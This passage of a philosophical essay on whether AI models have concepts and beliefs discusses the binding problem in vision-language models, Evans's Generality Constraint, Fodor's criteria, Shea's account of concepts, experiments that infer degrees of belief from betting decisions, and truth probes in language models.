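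The Potemkin framework has the same problem. It treats a model's whole pattern of answers as its interpretation f, so a single slip means that f differs from f* and that the model has misunderstood the concept. But people slip too. By the same standard, the interpretation of somebody who defined a haiku perfectly but once miscounted syllables would differ from f*, and a correct definition would no longer be a keystone even for people. To save the framework, Mancoridis and colleagues would have to set aside human slips as performance errors, and then do the same for models' slips where that explanation fits.

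A defender of causal roles could borrow the missing standard of correctness from functional theories of content. If training kept the Texas features because they led to true answers about Texas, then "Sacramento" under the swap counts as a malfunction, whether or not anyone holds Claude to account. But this would not make Claude responsible for the error, just as a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning but not to blame. Anyone who thinks that concepts require such responsibility will therefore not be persuaded by better circuit experiments, and would need to look instead at how a model responds over time to challenges from people who remember what it said.

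## Combining concepts in vision-language models

When researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones, Claude still inferred a capital, so one concept could take another's place. Recombination accounts require a thinker to be able to recombine all of its concepts this freely. A network can have every unit it needs for this and still be unable to do it, for example when it is shown a picture of two coloured shapes.

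### Why adding up concepts is not enough

Suppose a network has units for red, blue, cube and sphere. A red cube beside a blue sphere activates all four, and so does a blue cube beside a red sphere. If each active unit contributes a fixed vector, and the network describes a scene by adding these vectors up, it gets

red + cube + blue + sphere

in both cases. Nothing that works only from this sum can tell the two scenes apart. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem: a system that registers features separately must also keep track of which ones belong to the same object.

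Multiplication is one solution. Let the vectors be red = (1, 2), blue = (2, 1), cube = (1, 3) and sphere = (3, 1). The plain sum is (7, 7) for both scenes. Now multiply each object's colour by its shape, entry by entry, before adding. The red cube gives (1, 6) and the blue sphere (6, 1), which add up to (7, 7). The blue cube gives (2, 3) and the red sphere (3, 2), which add up to (5, 5). In general, the two totals differ by

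(red − blue) × (cube − sphere)

again entry by entry. This is zero only if there is no entry in which both the colours and the shapes differ.

A network could instead have a unit for each combination, but with 50 colours, 50 shapes and 50 textures it would need 125,000 units and would have to learn each one separately. It could also tag the features of each object, adding a vector p to the vectors for red and cube and a vector q to those for blue and sphere. If the network then adds all four tagged vectors together, the sum doesn't show which features belong together, because it includes p twice and q twice however the features are paired. Tags help only if the tagged vectors are kept separate, as they are in a language model, where every token has its own position.

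Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn this into a measurement. Let F be the list of features in a scene, O the list of objects and Z the network's internal state. The binding information in Z, over and above what the features provide, is

I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)

which is the uncertainty about the objects that remains once the features are known, minus what remains when Z is known too. If the two scenes above are equally likely, the features leave one bit of uncertainty. The plain sum removes none of it, and the products remove all of it.

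People also make binding errors. According to Anne Treisman's theory, attention combines features into objects one location at a time, and without it people may see illusory conjunctions, such as a blue circle and a red square when the circle was red and the square blue. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that vision-language models process all parts of an image in parallel, with no explicit step for selecting a location, and may therefore make the same kind of error.

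### What CLIP loses

CLIP behaves much as if it simply added concepts together. When researchers showed it a picture of a lemon and an aubergine and asked for the lemon's colour, it tended to choose purple. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) treats this partly as a binding failure, and found that further training mostly made it worse. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) paired the phrase "a green square" with an image that contained none, and found that CLIP's attention was split between a red square and a green circle.

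Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, paired pictures of two objects with a correct caption and a caption that swapped the objects' attributes. CLIP scored the correct caption higher 56% of the time on one set of pictures and 50% and 51% on two others, so its accuracy was about chance.

Yet CLIP's image and text vectors did contain the missing information. On the first set, a linear probe given only the image vector identified the colour of a given object in new scenes with 96% accuracy, and one given only the text vector reached 100%. Guessing among eight colours would give about 12%. The team also improved CLIP's matching by applying one learned linear transformation to the text vectors. A linear transformation cannot separate two captions with the same vector, so the captions' vectors must already have differed.

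In a follow-up, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, worked out how CLIP can contain this information and still fail to use it. CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of vectors for its objects, and an object's vector is roughly

vector for a red cube ≈ red + cube + remainder

where the remainder depends on the combination. The concepts alone account for most of the variation, up to 71% for images and 84% for text, but the remainder carries the binding. When the team subtracted the concept parts from image vectors, a probe's accuracy for single concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but for whole objects it only fell from 96% to 85%.

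However, the remainders seem to follow no simple rule. The team trained small networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its concepts, then tested them on objects the networks had not seen. A probe applied to the predicted image vectors never identified the right objects more than 20% of the time. CLIP's two encoders probably learned the remainder for each combination separately, in which case there is no reason to expect the image remainder for an unfamiliar object to match the text remainder.

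CLIP apparently did not learn a general way of combining concepts, but a network with its two-encoder design can. Uselis and colleagues trained small models with this design on artificial scenes. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on objects missing from the training data jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training rose from 30% to 40%. Across about 500 such models, those with the highest accuracy on new objects tended to have vectors that were best described by a formula that includes products.

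CLIP also compresses each image into one vector. Huang and colleagues found that in vision transformers, the type of image encoder that most of these models use, the summary position holds less than half of the binding information in a scene with several objects, while the image patch positions together hold almost all of it. This fits with the 96% that Koishigarina and colleagues measured, because storing the colour of one of two objects takes much less information than storing a complete list of objects. Many vision-language models pass the patch positions on to a language model, so they have more binding information available than CLIP's matching score does.

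### How later models keep track of objects

Language models solve a version of this problem by tagging each entity and its attribute as a pair. Millière and Buckner describe 2023 work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, which found that models add the same abstract vector, called a binding ID, to the activations for an entity and for its attribute. If a text says that the cube is in the kitchen and the sphere is in the hall, the cube and the kitchen get one binding ID, and the sphere and the hall get another. Swapping the vectors produces the expected errors, such as putting the cube in the hall.

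Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B uses places in the image as tags for objects. They showed it six objects and had it complete a caption that described five of them. The activations at the end of the caption distinguished the missing object's location in layers 19 and 20, and its colour and shape only later, around layers 23 to 27. The model seems to work out a location and then use it to look up what is there.

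To test this, the team showed the model four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one of them. They computed the average difference between the activations that mark two locations, then added it at one object and subtracted it at the other, leaving the objects' features in place. If the model uses location tags to look up objects, it should output the other object's colour. It did so 93–99% of the time when the team intervened in the layers that perform the lookup.

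The tags work regardless of what is at the location, as recombination requires. A mechanism that finds the colour at the top left will find green there as easily as red, even if green squares were uncommon in training. The mechanism also comes close to the step Treisman's theory requires, since it selects one location and retrieves its features.

The mechanism is less reliable when objects resemble each other. With 16 objects that differed widely, Qwen2-VL described the missing one correctly 79% of the time, but only 59% of the time when the objects shared a few colours and shapes. The location tags were also weaker in those images. Replacing them with average tags from easier images raised accuracy to 70%, closing about half of the gap, so some of the errors came from weak tags rather than an inability to combine the features. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language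 Models* (2026) traced similar signals about the order of objects mainly to the image encoder, with a secondary source in the language model, and corrected binding failures in natural images by amplifying those signals.

### How models of 2025 and 2026 score

Winoground, a test from 2022, has been the usual measure of whether models can combine words and images correctly. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes Winoground's 400 examples, each with two images and two captions. The captions may differ only in who does what, as in "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". A model gets full credit for an example if it scores both correct pairings higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would meet this condition one time in six, or 16.7% of the time.

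*Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports scores of 8.75% for CLIP and 10.75% for the later SigLIP 2, both worse than guessing. Models that nearly ignore word order should score about this low. If the two captions have almost the same vector, both will match the same image best, and one of those matches must be wrong.

People score 85.5%. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) gives an earlier best of 58.75%, which took elaborate prompting of GPT-4V, and reports that GPT-4.1 exceeded the human score with a method called SimpleMatch. The method relies on each caption belonging to exactly one image. This leaves only two possible pairings, so guessing would succeed half the time, and the result is not quite comparable with the human score. Still, GPT-4.1 could not have reached that level if it had treated captions as unordered lists of words.

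The best models of late 2026 are better than people at some relational questions. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about the layout of a scene after an object has moved, such as which object is now closer to another. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of the relational questions correctly and people answered 87.2% correctly, although they were given different subsets of the questions. People mostly erred by answering as if nothing had moved.

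*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) examines how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants, each based on a question that at least one recent model had failed. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which is in effect a binding problem. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

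The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and with repeated tries they could solve every family. But on average they were consistently right across tries and variants on only 85.8% of the families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The exam covers 20 kinds of task, many unrelated to binding, so these figures do not measure how well models combine concepts. They do suggest that inconsistency is the best models' main weakness on easy questions.

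### The Generality Constraint

Getting the cube's colour right in a picture is a modest achievement compared with what Gareth Evans required of thinkers in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). His Generality Constraint begins with someone who can think that a is F. This person must also have the conceptual resources to think

- that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception, and
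- that b is F, for every object b that they can think about.

Someone who can think that the cube is red and that the sphere is blue can therefore also think that the cube is blue and the sphere is red. A thinker with concepts of ten objects and twenty properties must be capable of 200 thoughts that each assign one property to one object. Evans required only that the thinker have the resources for these thoughts, so never thinking some of them because of tiredness or lack of interest does not count against a thinker.

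No single unit can satisfy this constraint. A unit for red is equally active in the two scenes at the beginning of this section, so its activity cannot distinguish thinking that the cube is red from thinking that the sphere is red. A unit for red cubes does distinguish the scenes, but it contributes nothing to thoughts about red spheres. Better units would not help, because two networks with the same units for colours and shapes could differ in which combinations they can represent. If one added the units' vectors and the other multiplied them in pairs, only the second could represent every combination. The constraint concerns what the whole system can do with its units, so even a perfectly selective, cross-modal lighthouse neuron could not show that the system meets it.

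Evans limited the constraint to properties that suit the object's category. A thinker might then have concepts of Julius Caesar and of prime numbers without being able to think that Caesar is a prime number. Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that the constraint should apply without this restriction. The thought about Caesar is absurd, but it still implies other things, such as that he is not divisible by four. People also rely on such inferences to interpret metaphors that cross categories, like Macbeth's remark that life is a walking shadow.

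On Camp's reading, a model should be tested on strange combinations as well as likely ones. This is also good experimental practice, because training data contain few sentences about prime emperors for a model to copy. If a model could place a red cube on a table but failed with a cube that was late for work, it would have something narrower than a concept of a cube on Camp's reading, but the failure might not matter on Evans's.

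Jacob Beck (2012) considered states that recombine only to some extent. Many animals can compare quantities approximately, with an accuracy that depends on the ratio between them. Suppose a pigeon can represent that 20 pecks are fewer than 40 and that 21 are fewer than 42. It has some representation of 20, of 21 and of the relation "fewer than", but it can't combine them to represent that 20 pecks are fewer than 21. Beck concluded that these states do not meet the constraint and are not conceptual. He also concluded that whether a given state meets it is largely an empirical question about how the brain represents things.

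Like the pigeon's errors, Qwen2-VL's become more common as the objects become more alike. But the pigeon's limit comes from the format of its representations, in which 20 and 21 are nearly the same. The experiment with replaced tags suggests that Qwen2-VL's errors come partly from unclear information about location. The model still had the features and the means of combining them, and did better once it had a clear location. Evans's constraint is compatible with that kind of failure, as it is with illusory conjunctions in people who see a picture too briefly. CLIP is closer to the pigeon. When it compares a picture with a caption for an unfamiliar combination, it apparently has no general rule that a clearer signal could help it apply.

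All of these tests use scenes or sentences that someone else supplies. A model that reports the colour of a red cube has combined *cube* and *red* for that task, but Evans's thinker can also wonder whether a cube is red without seeing it. The tests are therefore better at revealing a failure to recombine concepts than at establishing the general ability to do so.

### Compositionality and Fodor's criteria

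The usual explanation of this general ability is compositionality, the principle that the parts of a complex thought or sentence and the way they fit together determine its meaning. It would explain why anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either cannot explain abilities of this kind or explain them only by implementing a system of symbols with rules for combining them. The second outcome would not count against a network having concepts, since a network that implemented such a system would have whatever concepts the system had.

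Millière and Buckner find the evidence on the first half of the dilemma mixed. In tests with artificial languages, standard transformers were nearly perfect at handling familiar words in new positions within familiar structures. They did very badly with new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases, until researchers removed some misleading quirks from the tests' notation for meanings. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small invented languages, after which it matched people's accuracy in new ones and made some of the same mistakes. Critics found that it still failed on trivial variations, and took this as a sign of sophisticated pattern matching.

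Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested networks against conditions that Fodor set out in 1998. They made images that combined three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of edge, and gave each of the 18 combinations a made-up name. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal row of smooth-edged ovals. They tested five image encoders, two of them from CLIP, using linear classifiers that predicted the names and the component concepts.

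The encoders did well on three of the four tests:

- **Grounding.** A change of shape, layout or edge should change the name in the right way. Accuracy was about 98%. When each name had gone with one colour in 99% of the training images, the pretrained encoders still managed 75% on images that broke this link, compared with 5.6% for guessing.
- **Types.** A classifier for "vertical" should also work on combinations it had not seen in training. With little variety in the training examples it was right about 75% of the time, and it did better with more.
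- **Modularity.** Removing the information about layout should leave shape and edge intact. This mostly worked, though less cleanly for classifiers with little variety in their training.

All five networks failed the test of causality. Fodor held that concepts are mental causes, so if a network calls something a dax because it is an oval in a horizontal row, removing the information about layout should make the network unable to tell a dax from its vertical counterpart. But the networks still distinguished such pairs far better than chance afterward. Apparently, the name did not depend on the part of the encoding from which a classifier could read "horizontal".

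Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may have represented each combination as a separate symbol, alongside its components. This would count against recombination, because a symbol for "dax" that does not depend on *oval* and *horizontal* is like a unit for red cubes. They also looked for evidence that earlier layers built the combinations from the components. The components became readable first, but below the last layer, errors about an image's components mostly did not predict errors about its name.

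The removal method may also explain the failure. It removed only the direction from which layout was easiest to read, and other directions could have held the same information. Removing more directions damaged all the concepts at once, so that test was inconclusive. The location tags in Qwen2-VL are better evidence about causes, because changing them switched the answer to a particular other object. The images in the 2022 tests also combined concepts only with "and", as in oval *and* horizontal. Even a perfect result would not have shown whether a network can represent that the dog is chasing the cat, where the order matters.

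### Concepts that call up other representations

Shea accepts that concepts combine freely, but in *Concepts at the Interface* he argues that they also give access to what he calls informational models, which include visual imagery, cognitive maps, motor skills and stored beliefs. On his account, a concept is a temporary label in working memory that can combine with any other and take part in formal reasoning, whatever it is about. Combining labels in a new way can bring informational models together in a simulation.

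Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, illustrates both roles with lavender. Someone can infer that some plants are purple from the premise that lavender is a purple plant, without picturing anything. When deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door, the same person may imagine how it would look there and how the bees would sound in the morning, and recall that it grows well in a south-facing spot. They conclude that they should plant it directly from this simulation, without first turning everything into premises.

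In a 2026 review of the book, the philosopher Edouard Machery asks what connects a label to its own informational models and no others. Activation isn't enough, because thinking of cats may also make someone think of poetry. If everything a concept can activate belonged to it, its label would be connected to the whole mind. Restricting the models to those about cats doesn't help either, since it is unclear in what sense a motor routine for stroking a cat is about cats. Shea could perhaps reply that a model belongs to a label if the two came to work together through learning from interactions with cats. Anyone who looks for such labels in a network will have the same difficulty, because almost any activation there can influence almost any other.

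### Removing a vision–language direction

Despite this difficulty, the account makes a prediction about networks. If a model thinks as Shea describes, then some problems should depend on perceptual representations even when they come as plain text, while purely formal problems should not. A study from November 2026 provides a test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, took the average vector for text and the average vector for images in a model, and defined a direction v of length 1 that points from the second to the first. They then removed this direction from the activations while the model worked on text alone:

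new activation h′ = h − α(h · v)v

With α = 1, h′ has no component along v. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4).

The clearest result came from Chameleon-7B, which handles words and pieces of images as tokens of one vocabulary. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered its accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on the navigate task, in which the model must decide whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. It raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a task that involves evaluating logical expressions made of *true*, *false*, *and*, *or* and *not*. Removing any of 101 random directions did not have a comparable effect.

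The direction's role also seems to come from training on images. Removing it from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered its score on navigate by just 2 points. In the Qwen models, however, a direction taken from a vision-language model also selectively harmed performance on spatial tasks in a language model without vision. Text alone had therefore already produced something similar, and training on images seems to have strengthened it.

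The pattern held in nine of the ten models, and in the tenth once the team had computed the direction from real images in full sequences. It was less clear in some models than in others. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the intervention hardly affected navigate itself but did damage tasks with little spatial content. In BAGEL, which can generate images as well as interpret them, the intervention lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points, so it did not spare symbol manipulation there. Tracking a long series of non-spatial changes also depended on the direction to some extent.

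BAGEL and Janus-Pro, another model that generates images, use separate paths for the pictures they receive and the pictures they produce. In both, the direction that mattered selectively for spatial reasoning came from the path for producing pictures. Spatial information could also be read from the path for interpreting pictures, but the team found no way of removing it that harmed spatial tasks more than others. On Shea's account, simulation reuses systems for representing particular scenes, so the importance of the path for producing pictures is suggestive, but no more than that, because the evidence comes from only two models of this kind.

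These results are roughly what Shea would predict, but they test only half of his account. Zhang and colleagues removed the direction from every token at once, so they did not identify a label, and the results do not show that the item that combines with others also calls up the spatial information. They also say explicitly that they have not shown that the models construct an image-like scene. A simulation of a walk would need a state that changes with every step. Researchers could test for one by reading the walker's position from the activations after each instruction, changing that encoded position to another square partway through, and checking whether the answer changed to match.

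### Fisher's challenge and Shea's reply

Fisher uses Shea's account to argue that language models probably have no concepts. The account requires a concept to connect to systems for perception and action. Fisher argues that language models fail this requirement because they cannot see, smell or pick lavender, and so can't simulate doing so either. She adds that they seem to have no long-term memory of facts about lavender, and instead generate a likely continuation of the text afresh each time. She leaves open whether they at least share our ability to reason abstractly.

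Fisher's point about memory is hard to reconcile with what researchers have since found inside models, such as the step from Dallas to Texas in Claude. His point about the senses concerned text-only models. A vision-language model has at least some perceptual representations, and in Chameleon-7B, one direction that separates pictures from words matters for spatial reasoning about text. Fisher could reply that a direction is much less than the sight, smell and feel of a plant, and that no model in the study had any experience of moving a body.

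Shea agrees that current language models do not run the simulations that people do, but he is less sure that they lack the representations to run them. If a model has learned from text how similar the colours are to one another, that knowledge may already be a specialised representation of colour that it could use in a simulation. On the less demanding of his two definitions of "concept", a system could have concepts without being connected to sensory systems.

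He began his book by pointing to examples of concepts, namely the elements of the thoughts we have when we deliberate, rather than by defining them. It could turn out that even these elements do not recombine freely, and that human thinking is flexible because of a clever set of links between more specialised representations. We would then still have been talking about concepts, even though we were wrong about them. Someone who takes this view cannot use the Generality Constraint as a fixed test of whether machines have concepts, because people might fail it too.

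Shea suspects that it may matter most whether a system can combine its specialised representations into one connected picture of a situation, which he calls a global playground. Some models can now draw pictures as they reason, which might serve this purpose. *MentisOculi* (2026) tested this on visual puzzles of increasing difficulty. The newer of two Gemini image models produced clean and coherent intermediate pictures on the easier levels. On the harder levels, its errors built up from one picture to the next until the puzzle reached an impossible state, and the model did not detect and correct them. A person who imagines moving a sofa through a narrow door may also make mistakes, but usually knows that the sofa cannot pass through the wall.

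## Testing whether language models act on beliefs

A system that can combine *lighthouse* and *headland* can represent that a lighthouse stands on the headland without believing it. One way to find out what people believe is to see what they will bet on, a method decision theorists have used since Frank Ramsey proposed it in 1926. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried something similar with nine language models. They asked each model many differently worded questions about the same uncertain fact, then checked whether they could predict its answers from a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

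### One patient and sixteen questions

One of their cases is a 70-year-old man of normal weight who doesn't smoke, gets some exercise and reports no diabetes, high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease. The uncertain fact is whether he has chronic kidney disease. The model receives his profile with sixteen prompts, one at a time. Three ask how likely the disease is: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One simply asks whether to screen him. The other twelve put the decision in three different ways:

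- Screen him if the probability of disease is at least t.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains r points if he has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't.
- Decide whether to screen him, given that missing a real case costs r times as much as screening a healthy patient.

If p is the probability that he has the disease, the bet's expected gain is

p · r − (1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). The version with costs leads to the same threshold, because screening is better when p · r, the expected cost of not screening, exceeds 1 − p, the expected cost of screening. The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

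Suppose, for example, that the model assigns a 15% probability to disease. With r = 9, the bet has an expected value of 1.35 − 0.85 = 0.5 points, so the model should accept it. With r = 4, the expected value is 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25 points, so the model should decline. It should accept in all six decisions with thresholds of 5% or 10% and decline in the other six. No single probability is consistent with accepting at r = 4 and declining at r = 9, because the first choice implies a probability above 20% and the second implies one below 10%.

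### How the study estimates a belief

People don't meet this standard perfectly either, so Smolin and Wilder allow for noise. They treat the model's belief about a case as a hidden number z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no prompt j, they assume that

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ · (log-odds of z)

where the log-odds of a probability x are ln(x/(1 − x)). They require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief never makes "yes" less likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z equal −α/β, which gives its effective threshold. The probabilities that the model reports vary around z itself, and this ties z to the ordinary scale of probability.

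The larger β is, the more closely the decisions follow the belief. Suppose a prompt has an effective threshold of 20%. If β is 4, the model outputs yes about 20% of the time when z is 15%, and about 90% of the time when z is 30%. If β is 0.5, these figures are 46% and 57%, so the belief hardly affects the decision.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases and tested the result on others. For each new case, they calculated z from the answers to the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions. The formula's simplicity matters because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode any pattern of answers in one number, and a good fit would then not be evidence of belief. Adding a second hidden number or more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the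 predictions.

The study covered 500 cases in each of three domains. The first used the patients, who came from a US health survey. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

### Weak and strong models

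For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variance in the answers. The fit was much worse for less capable models and broadly improved with general capability.

The difference between the best and weaker models grew in harder tests. Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two of the three ways of presenting the decision and applied it to the third, then did the same with the three domains. Predictions remained accurate for the best models but became less accurate for weaker ones. The best models must therefore connect belief and decision in much the same way across settings, which separate habits for separate questions would not produce.

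Wording also tended to affect weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This could be a kind of risk aversion, as it might be in people, and it largely disappeared in the strongest model examined, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the best models, the answer to the single question that asked for a probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

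Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" describes highly capable models well but may not be a useful description of early ones. Since one of the weak models was Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, the contrast is about capability rather than age. They also think weaker models can have degrees of belief of a kind, because these models' answers still vary with the hidden number, even if the models don't treat that number as a probability.

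These results are not enough to establish that the models have beliefs. A hospital computer with a formula for kidney risk and the twelve decision rules would also fit the description, and few people would say that it believes anything. Every prompt also asked the model to reason before answering, so a model might calculate a probability in writing each time and then apply the stated rule. However, nobody programmed the language models with a formula for kidney disease, or with one that also works for werewolves and survey experiments. A believer should be able to apply its beliefs to new questions in this way, which the hospital computer can't do.

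All of these were one-off decisions, and the prompt supplied the goal. The study therefore doesn't test whether a model acts on a belief over a longer period or in pursuit of a goal of its own.

It is also unclear what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning the model had written. The same network can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient in different conversations. It may be more accurate to attribute such a belief to the network together with its current text than to the network alone.

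### From concepts to belief

Smolin and Wilder examined only outputs. Someone who starts from the units inside a network might try to reach belief by a shorter route:

1. Believing that p requires having the concepts in p.
2. A cross-modal unit is evidence that a system has such a concept.
3. So a system with the right units can believe that p.

The cases so far give reasons to doubt the second premise, since a unit can respond to both a picture and a word without supporting inference or recombination. Even if the units do establish that a model has the concepts, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise makes concepts necessary for belief, not sufficient.

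The argument seems better than it is because it works for people. If a child acquires the concept of a lighthouse, we can safely assume that she can now have beliefs about lighthouses, because we already know that she forms beliefs about other things and lacked only the concept. We don't yet know whether a network forms beliefs at all.

A lighthouse unit could be equally active whether a system believes that a lighthouse stands on the headland, supposes it or reads it in a brochure, so the unit's activity doesn't show which attitude the system has towards that proposition. It doesn't identify the proposition either, because the unit could be just as active for "There is no lighthouse on the headland", which contains the same concept but expresses the opposite proposition. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature likewise responds to mentions of the bridge whatever the text says about it.

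Adding more units would not be enough for belief. A unit for "no" would be active for both "no lighthouse, but a chapel" and "no chapel, but a lighthouse". The system also has to connect the negation to the right noun, which is another case of the binding problem. Even a state that represented the whole proposition could occur in a system that was only imagining that the proposition was true.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a system that represents a war might expect it, want it or suppose it for the sake of argument.

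If believing that a lighthouse stands on the headland requires the concept of a lighthouse, a system without the concept cannot have the belief. Good evidence that a system has the concept therefore removes one reason for denying that it has the belief.

### Looking for whole propositions

Chalmers wants interpretability research to look for what the argument leaves out. He calls this *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. The long-term aim is a "thought logger", a program that would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, an 80% credence that a certain queen move will lead to a win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

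A log would have to distinguish standing beliefs from current judgements. The belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing belief, which people hold even when they are asleep. In a network, standing beliefs would presumably be in the weights, and the judgements it is making at the moment would be in the activations.

No existing method comes close to a complete log. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located activations that were important when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then edited the model so that it completed the sentence with "Rome", and it even generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit changed something narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is.

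Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to reading whole propositions in 2024. One of their probes identifies names in a model's activations, another identifies countries, and a third finds which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." But researchers must specify in advance which kinds of proposition to look for.

Sparse autoencoders don't have this limitation, because they find features that researchers didn't specify in advance. Chalmers suggests that they could be used to log which concepts are active, but he rules out there being a separate feature for every proposition. A model's written reasoning consists of propositions, and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. However, it is often an inaccurate and very incomplete account of the process that produced the answer.

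Attitudes are even harder to identify. Researchers can train a probe for something like belief because they know which statements are true, but to train a similar probe for goals, they would first need to know the system's goals.

Chalmers is willing to speak of generalised attitudes to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Interpretability research can then proceed without settling whether a system really believes anything, but a successful log of these attitudes would leave that question open.

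### Four conditions for a representation of belief

A model that internally marked statements as true or false, and relied on these marks when it answered, would have something that concept units lack. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for counting such a mark as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

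*Accuracy* requires the mark to be mostly right about things the model should know. For example, it should classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein borrow the idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that we can interpret a stranger's words only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true. The test must use settled questions, so it could not include the question of whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

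*Coherence* requires the marks to be consistent with each other. If "Paris is in France" is marked true, "Paris is not in France" should be marked false, and "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

*Uniformity* requires a model to mark truth in the same way across subjects. If a direction in activation space separates true from false statements about cities, it should also do so for statements about numbers. A direction that pointed towards truth for cities but towards falsehood for numbers would not meet this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein present the condition as partly practical, because without it nobody could read a model's beliefs on a new subject.

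*Use* requires the mark to guide what the model does. Suppose a model picks an umbrella over a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers shift its internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should pick something else, such as the newspaper.

No single condition is enough. "True", "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" are different properties, but on a list of well-known facts all three may apply to the same statements. A mark for any of them could therefore be accurate, and coherence doesn't clearly distinguish them either.

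Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they doubted that behaviour would be informative enough. A language model can't collect its winnings, and probably wouldn't care about them if it could, so its bets might not reveal what it believes. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this doubt went too far, at least for strong models. Their models only had to answer sensibly about a bet whose payoffs the prompt specified, which didn't require them to want the points.

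### What truth probes have found

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with such probes. Herrmann and Levinstein later pointed out that the statements contained no negations. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when negated statements were included.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found out more about why this happens by training a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on such statements. But in layers 4 to 10, they classified almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true.

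A 2024 analysis by Lennart Bürger and colleagues helps to explain this reversal. They approximate a statement's activation as

activation ≈ m + τ · g + τ · s · q

where m is the average for statements of that type, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g separates true from false in both types, while q separates them in opposite directions. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly g + q. For negated statements, truth lies along g − q. If g and q are perpendicular, the probe's score for a true negated statement, compared with the average, is

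(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

which is negative wherever q is longer than g. Poulis and colleagues found that q accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and g for about 10%. At layer 12 they were about equal, and deeper in the model g took over. The probes correspondingly began to classify negated statements correctly in the middle layers.

An early layer might therefore register little more than the association between Paris and France, which is the same whether or not the sentence contains "not". This would be closer to a unit for a topic than to a judgement about where Paris is. The middle layers, however, contain something that depends on the whole proposition.

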